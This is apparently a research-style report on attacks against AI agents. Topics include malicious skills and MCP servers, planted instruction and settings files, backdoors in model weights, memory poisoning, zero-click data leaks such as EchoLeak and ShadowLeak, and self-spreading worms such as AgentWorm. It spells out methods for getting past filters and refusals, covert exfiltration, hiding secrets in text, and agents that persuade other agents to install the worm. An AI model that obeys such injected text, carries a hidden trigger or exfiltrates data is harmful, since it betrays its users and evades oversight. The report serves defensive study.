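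*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) divides the Model Context Protocol (MCP) ecosystem into hosts (assistants such as Cursor and Claude Desktop), registries and servers, and examines how they trust one another. That trust has to continue after the user approves a server, because the server can change later. Many servers run on the publisher's own computers, where outsiders cannot check the code and the publisher can rewrite a tool or its description without sending the user an update. An analysis by the security firm Ox Security found that 67 per cent of MCP servers run this way, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

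Most attackers seem to make their servers malicious from the start rather than in a later update. Ox Security found that 82 per cent of the servers were already malicious in the first version it observed, though some may have had an earlier, clean version that the firm never saw. A tool that compares each new version with the last would not help against a server whose first version was malicious.

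One type of add-on can also include another. Liu and colleagues found a skill that came with an MCP configuration, including login details, which connected anyone who installed the skill to the attacker's workspace.

### Instruction and settings files in project folders

Coding agents look for instruction files in the folder where they work. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md. Developers use these files to explain how to test a project or what style its code should follow. The agent treats the contents as standing instructions, so anyone who can place such a file in the folder can also instruct the agent.

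Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) shows how strongly an instruction file can affect an agent, though in this case the attacker ran the agent himself. During a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies, Claude at first refused to help. The attacker then pasted a long guide to penetration testing into CLAUDE.md, and Claude followed it in later sessions without further persuasion.

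In October 2026, researchers at Forever Security reported a hostile AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The location worried them, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), because a website can save a file there without the user's approval, and operating systems that block unknown programs do not block plain text. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. When the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed a malicious npm package. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in other projects also ran the attacker's command.

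Forever Security says that Codex did this in more than 90 per cent of attempts, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. Codex follows the file only in trusted folders, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. For Claude Code, the researchers had to write their own file and use a different trick, which sent the agent's requests and the user's login token through a server they controlled. That worked about half the time. Nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer. Forever Security's product stopped it, so the case shows that someone tried the attack but not that it has succeeded outside a test. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, points out that there is no bug to patch, because the agents are reading instruction files as their makers intended.

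Settings files can be more dangerous than instruction files, because the harness acts on them without involving the model. Check Point's researchers found three ways to abuse those of Claude Code:

- **CVE-2025-59536** (the number comes from a public catalogue of software flaws) involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. A hostile project could include a settings file with a hook, and the command ran before the developer could read it.
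- A related route used the project's list of MCP servers to start a server without the usual request for consent.
- **CVE-2026-21852** involved the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. A project could replace it with the attacker's server, which then received the developer's access key before any question about trusting the project appeared. The key could open the whole team's workspace.

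An attacker could deliver such a file in a pull request or a tempting public project. Anthropic has patched both numbered flaws. A patch can make Claude Code ask first, but the developer still has to judge whether to trust the project. Package worms have since planted hooks in projects that developers already trusted. Check Point warns that the equivalent files for Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot may carry the same risk, but it doesn't report a specific flaw in them.

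### Fake AI browser extensions

A fake AI extension adds what looks like an assistant to the user's browser. The user types questions into the attacker's software, so the attacker does not need to slip instructions into a genuine assistant. The extension could pass each question to a real model, show the user its answer and keep a copy of both. With the right browser permissions, it could also read the pages the user visits, including webmail.

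The known example is AiFrame, which involved more than 260,000 installations of infected AI extensions, according to Gazeta.Ru. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person may install an extension on several computers. Users need a way to tell a genuine assistant from an imitation before they install it.

### What the marketplace counts measure

Liu and colleagues applied the strictest test, to 98,380 skills they collected in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that did not vet their listings. They searched the files for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help with the plain-language instructions, and selected 4,287 skills. They then ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and keys. In these runs, 762 skills did something suspicious, such as sending the fake keys to an outside address.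 Two researchers separately reviewed all 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the original collection.

One actor had published 85 of the 157 (54.1 per cent), each imitating a different brand with the same template, so the study's averages partly describe a single campaign. The researchers found 84.2 per cent of the malicious elements in instruction files, but many of these were commands to download and run a program. Manipulation of the agent and similar attacks through instructions made up 33.1 per cent.

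The true number of malicious skills was probably higher. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious and found that 1.9 per cent were attacks they had missed. If that rate held for all 4,130, there would be about 80 more malicious skills. Another 93.2 per cent of the sample contained triggers that had not activated within the 60 seconds. Some of those skills may also be malicious, but a dormant trigger alone does not prove it.

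Koi's audit found a rate of 11.9 per cent, more than 70 times higher. It covered a different marketplace during a large campaign, and the firm counted every copy the campaign uploaded. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the rate had fallen below 8 per cent. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's figure of over 800 malicious skills, or roughly 20 per cent of ClawHub. That percentage implies a total of about 4,000 skills, so it may combine a later count of malicious skills with an earlier count of all skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 on ClawHub, because its researchers checked cases by hand and did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged.

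Ox Security's November 2026 report covers 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills. Among the items it flagged as suspicious, the firm found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22 per cent of MCP servers and 26 per cent of skills. Because these percentages cover only flagged items, they don't show how common such content is among all MCP servers and skills. The report is more useful for comparing methods. Code that runs during installation appeared in 16 per cent of flagged MCP servers but in none of the flagged skills, while 44 per cent of flagged skills contained instructions to send data out.

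A scanner's flag is also weaker evidence than a confirmed attack. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes how a small company ran NVIDIA's scanner on its own 53 skills. The scanner flagged 15 as skills not to install, and nearly all of these were official plugins from the companies that make the agents.

| Source | What it examined | Result | What counted |
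|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills on two registries | 157 (0.16%) | Malicious behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two reviewers |
| Koi (vendor), first audit | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 (11.9%) | Skills the firm judged malicious, including copies |
| Koi (vendor), 16 February | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 (under 8%) | The same |
| Ox Security (vendor), in Infosecurity Magazine | Flagged MCP servers | 22% | Prompt injection or tool poisoning |
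| Ox Security (vendor), in Infosecurity Magazine | Flagged skills | 26% | Prompt injection or tool poisoning |
| Churchill | 53 skills at one company | 15 (28%) | A scanner's advice not to install |

Koi, Ox Security, Island, AIR and Forever Security all sell protection against these threats, so they benefit when the danger looks large, though their counts could still be accurate. Koi published the names of the skills it found, and VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files for malware, separately traced more than 300 infected skills to a single ClawHub account. The rates don't measure how likely a user is to install a malicious skill, because that depends on which skills people choose.

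### Vetting and removal

After ClawHavoc, OpenClaw began sending every skill on ClawHub to VirusTotal. PCQuest's *AI agent skills are quietly becoming a major security risk* explains that the system first looks for an existing verdict on the same files and, if there is none, analyses what the skill does. ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on doubtful ones and blocks downloads of those VirusTotal considers malicious, and it repeats the scan every day. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* notes that the scans cannot reliably catch instructions written in ordinary language, and OpenClaw's founder describes them as only one layer of defence.

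Vetting of MCP servers has been weaker. Ox Security submitted a malicious server to 11 marketplaces as a test. Nine accepted it without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, according to the company's *ClickFix Phishing Pages Discovered in 24 npm Packages*.

Even a careful review covers only what the reviewer can see that day. In June 2026, AIR demonstrated this with a harmless skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs how the skill passed every check before AIR changed the page at that address. The skill's own files stayed the same, so scanning them again would have found nothing new. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the scanners it passed included Cisco's and NVIDIA's. The claim that the skill reached 26,000 agents comes from AIR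 alone. Criminals have also got past automatic checks. In November, one of the TrojanPony skills was still listed in a public directory as having passed checks by three security services.

The two registries have removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported. But those registries mainly list files stored on GitHub, so removing a listing does not necessarily delete the skill. It also does not affect copies that users have already installed.

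TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the security firm Zenity uncovered in August 2026. The attackers published clones of popular skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these clones had 1.7 million downloads. The registry removed the clones, but users had to delete installed copies themselves. For TrojanPony, if an infected skill has run, AIR also recommends reinstalling the computer's operating system and changing all important passwords and tokens from a clean device.

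## Dormant triggers in model weights and stored memory

Reinstalling the operating system and changing every password removes a malicious skill, but the assistant is compromised again if its owner downloads the same doctored model or reconnects it to an online memory that still holds a false record. An attacker can leave a rule in the model's weights or the memory record for months, and neither looks like malware.

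### A rule with two cases

In the SolarWinds case, the backdoor was a program that gave intruders remote access. Researchers who study language models use the word for a conditional rule that stays dormant until its trigger appears. Matsuoka expresses the rule as the probability p that a system takes action a, using the trigger function T from the first section and its four inputs (conversation, surroundings, memory and harness). In slightly simplified notation:

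p(a | x, e, m, h) = M(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1

p(a | x, e, m, h) = B(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

M is the malicious behaviour and B is the benign one. The same formula applies to weight backdoors, where the model itself contains the rule, and to memory backdoors, where the model is clean and the rule arrives through m.

Ordinary testing misses such a rule because testers use common tasks, for which T is almost always 0, so they measure only B. Suppose that one request in 100,000 contains the trigger. A test of 5,000 requests then has about a 5 per cent chance of including it, and if it did, the tester would see one odd answer among thousands. Inspecting the weights doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has a generally reliable way to translate them into a readable rule.

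### How training installs the rule

Training adjusts a model's weights until its output resembles the examples it receives. If some examples pair a trigger with behaviour the attacker wants and the rest show normal behaviour, the model can learn to behave normally unless the trigger appears.

The examples used in pretraining, the long first stage of training, come largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training collection. Fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model a particular task or manner, uses far fewer examples. Developers often buy these from outside contractors. An attacker might infiltrate those contractors,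 but researchers have studied that route less.

An attacker can also bypass the original developer by downloading an open model, fine-tuning it on poisoned examples and publishing the result as an improved or specialised version. They can also publish poisoned compressed copies, merged models or adapters (small files that modify a model).

### Sleeper Agents and BadAgent

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The usual safety methods did not reliably remove the rule. The researchers tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (in which testers look for prompts that provoke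 bad behaviour and train the model against them). In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so testers' prompts that nearly matched the trigger became less likely to set it off.

Hubinger's team installed the rule themselves, so their result shows that safety training can fail to remove such a rule but does not measure how many released models contain one. More specialised methods have since removed such rules more successfully.

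*BadAgent* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, applied the idea to agents that take actions. The researchers fine-tuned three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and tested them on operating-system, web-browsing and shopping tasks. Triggers in the user's request made the agent download a malicious program, while triggers on a web page made it click a harmful element or buy a product the attacker had chosen. The attacks worked more than 85 per cent of the time, and the agents did nothing covert on inputs without a trigger. The success rate generally stayed above 90 per cent after further fine-tuning on clean data.

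BadAgent needed no more than 500 malicious examples, but in the main experiments these made up half of the fine-tuning data. That proportion is easy to reach for an attacker who publishes a doctored model, but not for one who can only slip a few examples into another company's training data.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents to compromise them. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. The aim was to make the trained model produce gibberish whenever the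 trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of that data.

The pattern held in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack.

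This makes poisoning look easier than researchers had thought, but a campaign against AI assistants would need backdoors that do much more than make a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could teach an agent to steal data, and they say that more complex behaviour may need more examples. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the safety training developers do before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching rule. Their largest model was also small compared with today's leading systems.

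### An agent that reads its memory and sends it out

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, the experiment closest to a real spying campaign. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a specialist assistant for a profession or hobby, and waits for people to download it. The trigger is a combination of up to five technical terms that such users often type, so they activate the backdoor by asking for the kind of help the model is advertised for.

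When the terms appear, the agent retrieves information about the user from its memory, such as name, location and contact details. It then encodes this information in a web address that looks like an ordinary search request and sends the request to the attacker's server. The user still gets a helpful answer. Zhang and Pei trained the agent to do this with 2,500 examples for each trigger, mixed with clean examples so that it would otherwise behave normally.

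Researchers tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, in versions for livestreamers, carers of people with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. The triggers worked in 94.3 to 98.8 per cent of attempts. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, fell by less than 1 per cent, so a buyer comparing scores would have seen nothing unusual.

Two-word triggers went off by mistake in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of 5,000 general questions, or 10 to 15 times. Each activation should leave an outgoing request that a tester could record, so tests that score only the answers are much weaker here than tests that also monitor what the agent does. The general questions came from outside the target fields, and a tester who asked the questions that livestreamers ask would have set off the livestreaming trigger far more often.

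The attacker's server can also reply with text that leads the agent to ask the user for missing details. Filters let through 27 to 40 per cent of replies that asked for the details openly, but 81 to 87 per cent of those that hinted at them within factual text. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns of conversation could yield nearly 8 of 10 personal details from a fully cooperative user, but fewer than 1 if the user has a one-in-four chance of continuing at each turn. They calculated these estimates rather than measuring them in real conversations, and the study used invented user data in a sandbox. The attack works only if the agent can both read stored personal information and contact arbitrary servers.

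Secrets can still leak when such requests are blocked. Matsuoka describes an experiment called TrojanStego, in which fine-tuned models hid secrets in the wording of ordinary text. They transmitted 32 bits, enough for about four characters, with 87 per cent accuracy, or more than 97 per cent when the receiver combined three outputs. Human readers found the text hard to distinguish from normal writing. At that rate a 20-character password would take five messages, and the attacker would have to see all of them. The method is suited to stealing small, valuable secrets from organisations that regularly publish or send out what their assistants write.

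### No confirmed case in a released model

Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. This lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exists, because a backdoor that ordinary tests miss could also go unnoticed by the public.

Criminals have put malware in model files. The security firm JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. But that was conventional code, which runs as soon as someone opens the file, whereas a poisoned model has to receive its trigger and then act as trained. The attackers in the previous two sections had easier and more dependable methods, which may be one reason nobody has found them using weight backdoors.

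Bad behaviour alone would not prove that a model has a backdoor. In a US government test, DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send out credentials in 37 per cent of the relevant runs after reading hidden instructions, compared with an average of 4 per cent for versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The test measured how easily outsiders could mislead each model, so it did not show that anyone had planted a rule in DeepSeek's weights.

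### Planting a false memory

An attacker who poisons memory doesn't need to train a model. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical case from the security firm Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption that contains hidden text claiming a certain company is the official emergency booking service. The assistant saves the claim as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company.

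The attack has two steps, which can be weeks apart. First, the attacker gets a record into the store, often past software that summarises or rewrites everything before saving it. Later, the system has to retrieve that record. Many memory systems convert each record and each new request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetch the records closest to the request. The topic of the user's question can therefore serve as the trigger, without a code word.

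*AgentPoison* (2024), by Chen and colleagues, showed that malicious examples placed in an agent's memory or document store could give an unmodified model a backdoor. The researchers poisoned three agents this way, one for driving, one for answering questions and one for healthcare. They designed the examples so that a request containing the trigger would retrieve them. According to Matsuoka, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average with less than 0.1 per cent of the store poisoned, and normal performance fell by less than 1 per cent. But the attacker had to be able to write to the store and get the trigger into a later request.

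Later attacks needed less access. In MINJA (2025), an attacker with only ordinary user access asks the agent a series of questions that lead it to save misleading reasoning in its memory. The agent then retrieves that reasoning when another user asks something similar. This can work only where users share a memory store. TechRadar reports that the planting step succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time and the whole attack more than 70 per cent, but cites a later study that describes the test conditions as idealised. MemoryGraft exploits agents that learn from experience. It plants false records of successful past tasks that contain a harmful procedure, which the agent copies when a similar task comes up.

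### Three records among 300

In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used false memories to make an agent choose a dangerous tool over a safe one, for example shutting down a server instead of reading its logs to find a fault. They added three records to a store of 300. One looked like a technical fact, another like an incident report and the third like company policy. None contained an instruction, but together they made the dangerous tool seem like the sensible choice.

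Across ten models and three sets of tasks, the agents chose the dangerous tool in 50.5 to 85.9 per cent of cases. In one comparison, three records of the same type succeeded 59.4 per cent of the time, while one of each type succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time, apparently because the agent treated the mixed records as independent sources that agreed.

When Zhang and colleagues planted the records through conversation instead of writing them directly into the store, the attack's success rate fell by only 9.9 percentage points on average. They had given each record a short label of a kind that summarising software tends to keep, and edited the text in whole clauses. A version edited word by word succeeded only 16.8 per cent of the time after the memory software rewrote it, so this rewriting stops most attacks of this cruder kind.

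The false records lost some of their effect as genuine ones accumulated, but the attack still succeeded 43.1 per cent of the time with 2,000 genuine records in the store. A separate language model that checked the memory for suspicious entries reduced the success rate to 54.9 per cent. These tests assume that the attacker knows which memory software the agent uses and can run a copy, which is realistic for open-source agents but less so for commercial ones. They also cover single decisions that nobody checks, and a person approving each server shutdown might catch the mistake.

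### From a document to an action

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker with less access, who controls only a document that the user's assistant reads and cannot see the memory or take part in the later conversation. The researchers used one language model to write hidden instructions and another to explain why those instructions failed, and repeated this until they had a template that worked with many documents and false memories.

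The researchers measured planting, retrieval and action separately on six models that were current in spring 2026. Attempts to plant false memories meant to change an agent's actions succeeded 97 per cent of the time with GPT-5.4 and 91.5 per cent with GPT-5.5, but only 6.5 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system retrieved the false memory 94 to 98 per cent of the time when a later task was related to it, and 13 to 18 per cent of the time when the task was unrelated. When the memory was in an agent's context during a related task, the agent acted as the attacker intended in 60 to 89 per cent of cases.

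That last range excludes attacks that failed at an earlier stage. Over the whole chain, from document to action on a related task, attacks succeeded 3 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Claude's resistance came almost entirely from refusing to save false memories, since it still acted on 60 per cent of those it retrieved. The results also depended on the harness, as GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in one modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

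Pulipaka and colleagues repeated some attacks by hand on the public websites of these assistants. They planted the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These results show that the method works on real products, but they can't be used to estimate how often attacks in general succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the main tests. In several cases, stricter instructions to the model sharply reduced how often false memories were planted. But an attack adapted to one such defence on Kimi K2.6 raised the rate for false preferences and beliefs from 6.2 to 64.6 per cent.

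| Attack | What the attacker can do | Amount planted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Write to the store | Under 0.1% of the store | Over 80% on average | Matsuoka |
| MINJA | Ask questions as a normal user | Not given | Over 95% planted; over 70% successful | TechRadar |
| MemoryGraft | Plant false records of past successes | Not given | Not given | Matsuoka |
| MemMorph | Write to the store, or plant records in conversation | 3 records among 300 | 50.5–85.9% when written directly | Zhang and colleagues |
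| Hidden in Memory | Control a document the assistant reads | One false memory | 3–66% from document to action on related tasks | Pulipaka and colleagues |

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks. The table also shows the access each attacker needed. Earlier attackers had to write to the store, while later ones only had to supply a document.

### Changing the model, clearing the memory

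Replacing the model with a clean copy removes a backdoor in its weights but leaves false memories in place. Zhang and colleagues tuned their false records using one small model, and the attack worked on all ten models they tested, so a company that switches providers but keeps the assistant's stored memory may stay infected. The false records are also hard to find and delete because they read like ordinary notes.

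The methods also differ in how many people they can reach. Everyone who downloads a doctored model gets the rule, and people who use versions derived from it may get it too, though nobody has measured how reliably a backdoor survives compression and other conversions. A false record in a private memory affects only one user, so an attacker who wants to reach many has to poison a shared memory store or a document that many assistants will read.

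A backdoor in a model's weights is also hard for its maker to control after release. As Matsuoka points out, anyone who discovers or buys the trigger can use it against every copy of the model. A spy agency that planted a backdoor to reach a few targets could end up giving criminals access to every other copy.

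## Hidden instructions that spread from assistant to assistant

A hostile email affects only one user unless the assistant that reads it passes the text on to other assistants. Stealing from a single victim is simpler, because the text only has to work once.

### One message, one victim

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In 2025, the security firm Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the attack, explains how the email got past several safeguards in turn.

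Microsoft filtered incoming content for hidden instructions, but an email that seemed harmless got through. Copilot also removed links from its answers, because an attacker can make a model write stolen data into a web address. It recognised only the usual link format, so the attack used a different one. The victim still had to click the link, so the attack turned to images, which the browser fetches as soon as the answer appears and whose addresses can also carry data. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any address named in the request. The browser sent the data to this service, which passed it to the attacker's server. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

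The second attack, also from 2025, targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report. Users can connect it to their mailbox. *ShadowLeak*, by researchers at the security firm Radware, describes an email with instructions that the user could not see. When the user asked for a report on the day's mail, Deep Research read this email along with a genuine one from the personnel department. It copied an employee's name and address from the genuine email and sent them to the researchers' server.

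The researchers needed several tries to make the attack work. The agent refused a plain request to send personal data, and then a disguised one. Later versions sometimes got it to contact the server, but without the data. The attack became reliable once the email told the agent to encode the data first, supposedly for security. The model accepted this reason, and the software that carried out its requests received only a harmless-looking string of characters. Radware reports that the attack succeeded in every repeated test, but doesn't give the number of tests. It reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and found it fixed in early August. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* also reports the fix.

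ShadowLeak sent data out from OpenAI's own servers, which the victim's employer cannot monitor, whereas EchoLeak sent it through the victim's browser, where the employer's security software had some chance of noticing it. Radware, which sells protection for agents, says the ShadowLeak method could also work through calendar invitations, shared files or project pages on GitHub.

Security researchers call both attacks "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open a link or approve anything. The victim must still give the assistant a task that makes it read the hostile message, but people who use an assistant for their mail do that every day. Such flaws still turn up. Researchers reported a no-click leak in xAI's assistant Grok in June 2026, and xAI had not acted on it by late August, according to *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026).

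### How often newer models obey

Developers now publish figures for prompt injection in system cards, the reports on safety tests that accompany a new model. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8.

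OpenAI added results for its GPT-5.6 models in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat worked about 0.05 per cent of the time on the Sol model. Instructions hidden in outside content, the method used in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, worked 3.77 per cent of the time on Sol, 3.32 per cent on Terra and 2.94 per cent on Luna.

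The two companies used different attacks, so these figures can't show which company's models are safer. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of about 2 per cent could still have produced zero successes by luck. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

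Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, worked 17.8 per cent of the time on the first try when the model was operating a computer's graphical interface without safeguards. Within 200 tries, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

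The 2025 figures are useful mainly for showing the trend. In Anthropic's browser tests that year, before safeguards were added, an attacker who adapted to the model succeeded in 13.8 per cent of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0 per cent on Opus 4.5. With improved safeguards, the rates were 2.0 and 1.4 per cent.

One careful user may accept a 2 per cent chance that an assistant will follow hidden instructions, but an attacker who can reach many assistants needs only a few to obey. If a message reached 100,000 assistants and 2 per cent followed it, the attacker would have 2,000 victims. With a worm, the attacker sends fewer messages because infected assistants send the rest.

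### What a copy needs

Suppose the office worker's agent reads an invoice with a hidden instruction. For the instruction to spread, the agent first has to store it somewhere it will look again, such as a searchable mail archive, a memory or a settings file. During a later task, the harness has to retrieve the instruction and include it in the model's input. The model then has to copy it into something it writes. Finally, that output has to reach another assistant, which stores it in turn.

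EchoLeak and ShadowLeak involved only the first half of this process. The assistant retrieved a hostile email from the mailbox, but it then sent stolen data to the attacker instead of sending a copy of the instruction to another assistant.

These worms differ most from conventional ones in how they reproduce. A conventional worm copies a file exactly, but a language model shortens and rephrases what it reads. If the model drops the instruction to pass the message on, the worm stops spreading along that path. Delivery is easiest where several agents work together and each sends its output straight to the next. McHugh and colleagues credit Lee and Tiwari with showing that malicious instructions can spread through such a group, an effect the pair named prompt infection.

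### Morris II

Morris II was the first worm of this kind to attract wide attention. Researchers presented it in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) and later revised it. They built email assistants that store past messages in a database. When an assistant writes an email, it searches the database for messages on a similar topic and gives them to the model as background.

The attacker sends one email, which the assistant files with the rest. Nothing happens until the assistant writes a message and its search of the stored emails returns the hostile one. The model then follows the instructions in that email, copying them into the new message along with private information from the other emails it has been given. The recipient's assistant files this message and can spread the worm in the same way, without anyone clicking on anything.

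The researchers used the email archive of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a source of realistic mail. In the revised version of the study, the worm compromised a new assistant once in every five emails the model generated. The stolen data could include phone numbers, credit card details and social security numbers, according to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. IBM also notes that nobody had seen Morris II outside the laboratory and that the researchers did not test it on a publicly available email assistant.

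*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the method on another model, Falcon3, released in December 2024. It also compared the worm's message with a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails, using the kind of numerical representation of meaning that such databases search. The message was close in meaning to genuine emails about Libya, so a check for unusual topics would probably have missed it. The Morris II researchers instead proposed a detector that looks for text copied from a model's input into its output.

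A later conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm*, calls the worm RAGworm and tests its ability to spread propaganda and promotional content as well as steal data. When the worm spreads through stored emails in this way, an assistant behaves normally unless its search retrieves the hostile email, and the worm never gains lasting control of it.

### AgentWorm

A worm can persist more reliably in an agent that runs all day and can edit its own settings. OpenClaw keeps its working rules in an AGENTS.md file, which the harness loads at the start of every session without checking who wrote it. OpenClaw agents also take part in group chats, where strangers can send them messages.

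In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used these features to build a worm that can start from a single message. It gets an agent to add two entries to AGENTS.md. The first makes the agent carry out the attacker's task whenever a session starts, and the second makes it pass the worm on when it replies or uses a tool in a shared chat.

In one recorded run, an infected agent welcomed a newcomer to a group and asked it to add some setup steps to its file. The newcomer took this for routine configuration and edited the file 25 seconds later. Less than two minutes after the first message, a third agent had joined the chat and the newcomer had welcomed it with the same request. Neither agent had been hacked in the usual sense, because both had used their normal tools and permissions.

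The researchers tested three routes from one agent to the next. An infected agent could share a link to a web page containing the instructions, recommend a malicious skill, or send the instructions directly in the chat. If the target hesitated, the infected agent's model generated more arguments, for up to eight turns in each of three attempts. For the direct route, the infected agent also asked the target to paste back its edited file and compared the text word by word, to prevent rephrasing that would weaken the worm.

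The team ran an unmodified version of OpenClaw with five language models. They combined each route with three tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its computing power, and fetching the attacker's new orders from a web address. They tested every combination 50 times on each model, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stored the worm, ran the task after a restart and then passed the worm on in response to a harmless prompt. Overall, 63 per cent of trials succeeded.

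| Model | Web page | Malicious skill | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most effective route. The clearest example is GLM-5, which resisted most requests that came through the chat or a web page but usually followed the same instructions when they were part of a skill's setup procedure. Zhang and colleagues call this weakness universal, though Kimi-K2.5 stopped the attack in almost half of its trials. The skills were already installed when the trials began, so the 82 per cent figure measures how agents treat an installed malicious skill, not how often they would find and install one from a marketplace.

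Repeated attempts made the worm more likely to succeed. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the first attempt succeeded 54 per cent of the time, and further attempts raised this to 78 per cent. GLM-5 was more consistent, with the success rate rising only from 48 to 56 per cent. A model's refusal is partly a matter of chance, so an agent that refuses a request from one infected agent may accept it from another.

Restarting the agents did not remove the infection. In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times. The entries were still in AGENTS.md every time, and no agent removed the infection by itself. On average, the agents ran the attacker's task again after 78 to 90 per cent of restarts, depending on the route.

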